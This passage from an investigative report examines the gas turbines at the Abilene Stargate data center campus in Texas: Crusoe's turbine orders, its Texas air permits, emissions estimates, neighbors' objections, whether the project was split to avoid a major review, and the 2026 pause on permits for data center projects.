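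Crusoe could also have financial reasons to run the turbines when the grid is working normally, which would go beyond ordinary backup use. If gas costs $3 per million British thermal units, the fuel for one MWh from these turbines costs about $27, well below the roughly $65 that Lancium expects wholesale power to cost. Maintenance would narrow the gap, but the turbines could be cheaper than the grid on days when power prices are high. Running them during the four summer peaks would also cut the campus's transmission charges.

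Since March 2026, the campus has had enough substation capacity to run without the turbines, so they have most likely served mainly as backup. Records of running hours or fuel use could confirm this. The draft permit requires the owner to keep records that show compliance, which may include, for example, hours of operation.

### The proposed 41-turbine plant

In 2025, Crusoe applied to build a much larger gas plant at the site. Floodlight counts 41 more turbines and 18 more generators in the application. Global Energy Monitor puts the turbines' capacity at 1,398 MW, with a planned start in 2027. That is 34.1 MW per turbine, the same as the GE units already there. With the existing plant, the site would have almost 1,760 MW of gas turbines.

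Global Energy Monitor also lists 190.9 MW of proposed diesel generators. This may be the total for all 80 generators, since it is exactly 21 MW more than the capacity of the existing 62. If it were the capacity of the 18 new ones alone, each would produce 10.6 MW, several times as much as any generator now on the site.

TCEQ's *Plain Language Summary for New Source Review (NSR)* for the larger plant, application 182126, describes it as equipment "for onsite consumption in data center buildings" but does not identify the buildings. It gives the same site name and coordinates as the existing plant. The eight Stargate buildings already have a 1.2 GW grid connection, so they would not need another 1.4 GW of gas power for normal operation. This suggests that Crusoe wanted the plant for an expansion.

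State construction records show an expansion of two buildings. The Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation's *Architectural Barriers Project Details Page* (2025) places "Abilene Building 9" on the south side of the existing site and gives a completion date of April 2027. The department lists Building 10 with the same floor area and a completion date of May 2027. These are probably the buildings in Microsoft's project next door, because that project also has two buildings and should receive its first power in 2027.

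If so, the 41-turbine plant and the 900 MW plant announced for Microsoft may be two versions of one project. Crusoe filed its application while OpenAI and Oracle were still expected to use the expansion, and it could have kept the plant when the customer changed. This link is an inference, because neither TCEQ's summary nor Global Energy Monitor's entry mentions Microsoft.

The sizes also differ by about 500 MW. Spare turbines could explain part of the gap, because a data center that depends on its own plant needs extra units to cover repairs and breakdowns. But 27 of the 41 turbines could produce 900 MW, leaving a generous reserve of 14. Crusoe may have reduced the design since 2025, or it may intend some of the turbines to back up the Stargate buildings. Crusoe is less likely to be planning both plants in full, since together they would supply about 2.3 GW to a 900 MW expansion.

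### Crusoe's turbine orders

Crusoe ordered ten GE LM2500 turbines in December 2024 and another 19 in June 2025, according to Cleanview. The 29 turbines have a combined capacity of nearly 1 GW, and the five already running at Abilene are presumably among them.

Cleanview suggests that most or all of the others could be for Abilene too, because 29 GE turbines and the existing Titans would total about 1.2 GW, the planned size of the campus. This match is weak evidence, because the grid connection alone covers 1.2 GW. GE Vernova says only that the turbines are for "Crusoe's data centers", in the plural.

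The application for the larger plant supports Cleanview's view better because it includes the same turbine model. The 24 turbines left from the order could fill more than half of the 41 places. According to Cleanview, Crusoe's other big gas plant in Texas, planned for a Google data center in Armstrong County, uses a different GE model, the LM6000, so the remaining turbines would not go there. Crusoe could still send them to another state.

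As far as the companies have disclosed, Crusoe's other deals do not add to Abilene's capacity. In April 2026, PROENERGY (2026), a maker of gas turbine plants, announced that it would supply equipment for Crusoe's data centers, but it did not say the order was for Abilene. Crusoe also has a separate 4.5 GW gas venture with the investment firm Engine No. 1. Data Center Frontier's *Crusoe Adds 4.5 GW Natural Gas to Fuel AI* covers that venture alongside the growth of the Abilene campus.

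## Air permits, emissions and local objections

Texas approved the existing turbines and diesel generators through minor permits, which require no notice to neighbors. The application for the larger gas plant is the first at the campus to need a full environmental review, and the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality has not yet ruled on it.

### The 2024 minor permits

A company in Texas needs TCEQ's authorization before it builds equipment that pollutes the air. For common types of equipment, the agency has written the conditions in advance, and a company that meets them only has to register. Crusoe used authorizations of this kind in 2024: a standard permit for the turbines (number 177263), based on conditions for power generation in West Texas, and permits by rule for the diesel generators. Bruce Buckheit, a former head of air enforcement at the US Environmental Protection Agency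 (EPA), told Floodlight that states use such permits for "small things that happen a lot", such as gas stations and dry cleaners.

Neither kind requires an environmental study, a public notice or a comment period. According to Route Fifty's *In the West Texas oil patch, companies plan gas power plants* (2026), many data center gas projects of up to 500 MW have received their permits within a month. One company applied on December 23 to install 206 gas generators, totaling 519 MW, outside San Antonio, and received its permit in January.

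A 360 MW plant can count as a minor source under federal rules. In areas that meet federal air standards, a new plant of this type needs a major permit if it could emit 250 tons a year of any one regulated pollutant. Since a 2014 Supreme Court ruling, greenhouse gases alone cannot trigger this requirement. A plant may therefore have permission to emit more than a million tons of carbon dioxide and still be a minor source.

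Companies can avoid a fuller review by staying below such thresholds. Floodlight identified 38 Texas data centers that had received minor permits for on-site power since 2024, and more than half had estimated their nitrogen oxide emissions at just under the level that would trigger that review. One near San Antonio estimated 99.8 tons a year, where the local threshold is 100. An estimate this close to the threshold is legal if the company's actual emissions stay within the limit.

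### The federal operating permit

Larger sources also need a federal operating permit, which gathers all the air rules for a site into one enforceable document. The owner of the Abilene site applied for its permit, number O4721, in January 2025. TCEQ's draft permit has a five-year term and incorporates the conditions of the minor permits. The owner must keep monitoring records for five years, certify its compliance at least once a year and report any deviations.

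A site is generally "major" for its operating permit if it can emit 100 tons a year of a pollutant, so it can be major for that permit and "minor" for its construction permits. In the ownership papers that Meszaros sent to TCEQ, the campus association classed the site as a major source of nitrogen oxides, carbon monoxide and volatile organic compounds (fuel vapors and similar gases). If both classifications are right, the site may emit between 100 and 250 tons a year of each.

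Residents can comment on a draft operating permit and ask for a hearing. TCEQ's *Notice and Comment Hearing* (2026) announced such a hearing for a Vantage data center in May 2026. But comments must concern whether the permit contains the right rules, and by then the plant may already be built. James Doty, who monitored air quality at TCEQ for nearly 30 years, told Floodlight that once a data center gets its operating permit, "it's too late" to stop it.

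TCEQ had not issued the Abilene permit when it prepared the draft in October 2025, and it is unclear whether the agency has issued it since. The turbines could run in the meantime because federal rules generally let a site operate during the review if it applied on time.

### The major permit for the larger plant

Crusoe's 2025 application for the larger plant, number 182126, goes through a much stricter process. Crusoe has to use the "best available control technology", meaning the most effective pollution controls that TCEQ considers achievable at a reasonable cost. It also has to show with computer models that the plant's emissions would not raise local air pollution above federal limits. The public can comment, and affected neighbors can request a contested case hearing, a trial-like proceeding before an administrative judge.

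TCEQ has written a draft permit. On November 20, 2026, it announced a public meeting in Abilene for December 21, according to Deceleration's *Abilene Longhorn Data Center Public Hearing Called for Dec. 21* (2026). The headline uses the word "hearing", but a public meeting is different from a contested case hearing. According to Sierra Club's guide for residents (2026), people at a public meeting can question the agency and the company, and their comments enter the official record, but TCEQ makes no decision there.

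The draft would allow 1,330 MW of new capacity, while Global Energy Monitor lists 1,398 MW. The lower figure matches 39 turbines of 34.1 MW each, so Crusoe may have dropped two of the original 41 during the review.

| Authorization | Equipment | Public involvement | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard permit 177263 | Ten existing turbines | None required | In force |
| Permits by rule | 62 diesel generators | None required | In force |
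| Operating permit O4721 | Existing site | Comments, hearing on request | Draft in October 2025, issuance unconfirmed |
| Permit 182267 | Diesel fuel for five existing turbines | Notice and comments | Application filed, decision unconfirmed |
| Major permit 182126 | Larger gas plant | Comments, public meeting, possible contested case hearing | Draft, meeting on December 21 |

### What the permits allow

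According to Floodlight, the minor permits let the existing turbines and generators release over 1.6 million short tons (2,000 pounds each) of greenhouse gases a year, plus 1,000 short tons of other harmful pollutants. These are legal maximums, and actual emissions are usually lower.

The greenhouse gas figure only makes sense if the turbines run almost constantly. At full output all year, they would generate:

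360.5 MW × 8,760 hours = 3,157,980 MWh

Dividing 1.6 million tons by 3.16 million MWh gives about 0.51 tons per MWh, close to what the fuel alone would produce. A turbine of this kind burns roughly 9 million British thermal units of gas per MWh, and each million releases about 117 pounds of carbon dioxide, for a total of 0.53 tons per MWh.

If Crusoe uses the turbines only for backup, as it says it will, they should emit far less than the permit allows. Running all ten for 200 hours a year would generate 72,100 MWh and emit roughly 37,000 tons, about 2% of the permitted amount.

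Deceleration gives a figure of nearly 6.8 million tons of greenhouse gases a year for the larger plant, or 0.58 tons per MWh if all 1,330 MW ran constantly. By that figure, the two plants together could legally emit about 8.4 million tons a year. Actual emissions would depend on how much power the buildings they served used. If the larger plant supplied only the 900 MW project next door, which is likely but unconfirmed, it would emit about 4.6 million tons a year even if those buildings always ran at full power.

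The other pollutants matter most to people living nearby. Nitrogen oxides irritate the lungs and help form ozone, while fine particles can pass from the lungs into the blood. The figures in the next table come from two TCEQ documents, both titled *Plain Language Summary for New Source Review (NSR) Initial Application*. Those for the larger plant are from number 182126, and those for the five GE turbines are from number 182267, the request to burn diesel.

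| Pollutant (tons per year) | Larger plant | Five existing GE turbines, with some diesel |
|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen oxides | 760 | 78 |
| Carbon monoxide | 870 | 83 |
| Volatile organic compounds | 816 | 116 |
| Particles up to 10 micrometers | 451 | 44 |
| Fine particles (included in the row above) | 313 | 44 |
| Sulfur dioxide | 234 | 27 |

The larger plant's figures add up to about 3,100 tons, counting the fine particles once. A notice by the monitoring group Oil & Gas Watch, published in Deceleration, gives "over 1,600 tons" of criteria pollutants, the ones with federal air standards. The notice gives no reason for the difference. Crusoe may have lowered its estimates during the review, or the group may have left some pollutants out. Nitrogen oxides and carbon monoxide alone come to 1,630 tons.

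Floodlight found that backup generators at Texas data centers may emit nearly 2,500 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, more than triple the amount from the state's newest coal-fired power plant. By that comparison, the larger plant at Abilene could emit about as much as the coal plant does.

### Emissions from the campus's grid power

The air permits don't cover most of the campus's likely emissions, because power plants elsewhere produce them. ERCOT power averaged about 0.37 tons of carbon dioxide per MWh in 2023, according to EPA's eGRID database. At that rate, the 10.5 million MWh the campus would use in a year at full draw would produce about 3.9 million tons. The average is probably a little lower now, since Texas has added so much solar power.

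The campus probably adds more emissions than an estimate based on that average, because the plants that meet extra demand in Texas usually burn gas. An efficient combined-cycle plant emits about 0.4 tons per MWh, and an older or simple-cycle plant emits 0.5 to 0.6. At those rates, the campus would add between 4.2 and 6.3 million tons a year, minus any emissions avoided by using wind and solar power that would otherwise go to waste.

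| Source of power | MWh per year | Tons per MWh | Tons per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing turbines, 200 hours | 72,100 | 0.51 | 37,000 |
| Existing turbines, all year | 3.16 million | 0.51 | 1.6 million |
| Grid, average rate | 10.5 million | 0.37 | 3.9 million |
| Grid, marginal gas plants | 10.5 million | 0.4 to 0.6 | 4.2 to 6.3 million |

The grid rows are also upper limits, because they are calculated as if all eight buildings drew their maximum power every hour. With six buildings, emissions at the average rate would be about 3 million tons. None of the figures include methane that leaks from gas wells and pipelines.

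If the turbines serve only as backup, grid power accounts for about 99% of the campus's carbon emissions. Running them all year would change the total by less than 1.6 million tons, because the campus would then take less power from the grid. If that grid power came from marginal gas plants, the net effect could be anywhere from about 300,000 tons more to 300,000 tons less. The amount of electricity the campus uses therefore matters more for the climate than whether Crusoe generates it on site, though the location of the turbines matters a great deal to the neighbors.

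### The neighbors

Omaira Garcia lives on a small ranch about 500 yards from the gas plant and can see its exhaust stacks from her kitchen window. She told Floodlight she learned of the data center only after construction started in the summer of 2024, when dust began to cover her home. Another neighbor, Paul Daniel, 81, also said nobody told him until it was too late to leave.

The timing supports the local objectors. Crusoe started building in June 2024, before the companies announced the project on July 18. Abilene's development corporation had publicized a bitcoin and computing site in 2021, so the plan to use the land for a data center was public, but residents would not have learned about ten gas turbines from a news release about a bitcoin site. The minor permits did not require Crusoe to tell residents either.

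Garcia also described trash along the fences and traffic that sometimes blocked her driveway. She tried to sell the house but received no offers. Crusoe replied that it takes "quality-of-life concerns seriously" and is committed to being a responsible neighbor. It said its investments were helping pay for fire trucks, school expansions and road improvements in Abilene. Those benefits go to the city as a whole, but Garcia said the developers had never contacted her family. She heard about the application for the larger plant from Floodlight's reporters. OpenAI did not respond to their requests for comment.

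The neighbors' fears about their health are harder to assess. The permits limit emissions from the stacks, but the pollution people breathe also depends on the wind, stack height and how often the turbines run. The existing turbines would emit a small fraction of their limits if they ran only as backup. The larger plant would emit a larger share of its limits if it became the main supply for new buildings, because it would then run around the clock.

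### Did Crusoe split the project?

Buckheit told Floodlight that Crusoe's staggered applications could violate EPA's policy on "aggregation", and said, "All of this should have been rolled into one permit." Doty and Kathryn Guerra, who worked at TCEQ for nearly four years and is now at the advocacy group Public Citizen, think their old agency should have required a major permit from the start.

Aggregation means counting related pieces of a project together. Without it, a company could divide a large plant into parts that each fall below 250 tons and never face a major review. Under a policy EPA adopted in 2009 and reaffirmed in 2018, regulators should combine changes that are "substantially related", meaning they depend on each other technically or economically. Building changes close together in time does not by itself make them related, and EPA presumes that changes three or more years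 apart are separate. Texas runs its own federally approved permit program, which gives TCEQ some freedom in applying the policy.

EPA also has older guidance on what it calls "sham" permits, where a company accepts the limits of a minor permit only so it can start building early, while already planning a plant that would exceed them. One warning sign is an application for a major permit soon afterward.

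Several facts support the charge. Crusoe applied for the larger plant within about a year of getting its minor permits. Both plants have the same TCEQ site number, and half of the existing turbines are the model that Crusoe wants to add. The association holds the existing permits and Crusoe applied for the new one, but that hardly makes the plants separate operations, since a Crusoe manager signed the association's permit papers. Doty said he doubted that Crusoe had made "some last-minute decision to suddenly expand".

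Floodlight also points to promotional material from May 2025 in which the developers said they had contracts for 1.2 GW by the end of that year. That figure may not refer to gas, because the campus's grid connection is also 1.2 GW and Lancium had reported the connection's approval two months earlier.

The best argument for treating the two plants separately is that each is useful without the other. The existing turbines can back up the first buildings whether or not Crusoe adds more, and the eight Stargate buildings have enough grid capacity to run without the larger plant. If the larger plant is for a later expansion with a different customer, the two are not obviously dependent on each other and would probably not be combined under EPA's test. Evidence that Crusoe was already planning the larger plant in 2024, such as financing documents or engineering drawings, would change that conclusion.

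A narrower version of the charge concerns only the equipment already on site. The turbines and the diesel generators have separate minor permits, and the number of generators grew from 18 to 62. If their combined emissions of any one pollutant could reach 250 tons a year, the existing site should have had a major permit. The total of 1,000 tons for all pollutants does not show whether this is the case, because each pollutant could still be below 250 tons.

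TCEQ did not answer Floodlight's specific questions. It replied that it issues only permits that comply with state and federal rules, including those on public participation, but did not explain why it treated the plants separately. Crusoe does not address the separate treatment in its published replies.

The legal charge is plausible but unproven. The complaint about public participation is stronger, because residents had no chance to comment on the first ten turbines before Crusoe built them. The current review can't restore that chance, although its air quality models should account for pollution from the existing turbines. Guerra considers approval of the larger plant "a foregone conclusion".

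She also doubts that TCEQ can enforce the permits it issues. She said the agency had more than 1,400 unresolved enforcement cases and had closed 39 in the past year. TCEQ replied that it carried out more than 100,000 investigations in 2025, and it attributed its low number of enforcement actions to "high overall compliance rates". That doesn't explain the backlog, which consists of cases where the agency has already found a reason to act.

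### The 2026 pause on air permits

On September 21, 2026, Governor Abbott told TCEQ to stop approving permits for data center projects until ERCOT finished its ongoing audit of their requests for grid connections. The order did not affect the existing turbines, which already had their permits, but it prevented TCEQ from approving the larger plant.

Some approvals continued after the order, and the groups FracTracker Alliance and Public Citizen found 35 permitting actions in the weeks that followed (Baddour, 2026, *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott’s Pause, Report Finds*). TCEQ said it suspended the permits, and it then shut down its automated filing system and required paper applications (The Gilmer Mirror, 2026, *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*, reprinted from The Texas Tribune).

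These were probably not permits for large gas plants. TCEQ also handles stormwater permits for construction sites. Cleanview checks the state's air permit database every day and saw no approvals of data center gas plants for almost two months (Thomas, 2026, *Texas Just Started Approving Data Center Permits Again*). The lapses therefore do not suggest that the Abilene application moved ahead during the pause.

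Abbott lost the election on November 3 to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised to keep approvals paused until the legislature passed new laws. Ten days later, his office notified TCEQ that ERCOT had finished gathering information on how data centers affect communities, and the agency resumed approvals. Public Citizen objected in *Lame-Duck Data Center Rush* (2026) that TCEQ had done so without telling the public. When it resumed, TCEQ could not yet have used ERCOT's full findings, which were not due until December 10.

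The state approved about 5 GW of on-site gas plants for data centers that week, as Thomas (2026) reported in *Texas Clears the Way*. One permit allows a 2.6 GW plant at Stargate Frontier, another OpenAI campus, in Shackelford County. Four days after approvals resumed, TCEQ announced the December meeting on the Abilene plant.

Hinojosa takes office on January 19, 2027, and has said she cannot stop data centers that already have their permits, so it matters whether the larger plant gets its permit before then. The schedule is tight because the public meeting is only 29 days before the inauguration, and TCEQ staff must answer the public's comments in writing before the agency can issue the permit. A successful request for a contested case hearing would probably delay the decision by months.

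If the application is still pending on January 19, a new pause could stop it, at least temporarily. But Hinojosa would need TCEQ's cooperation, because the governor does not issue permits herself. She appoints the agency's three commissioners, and the ones she inherits will be Abbott's appointees.
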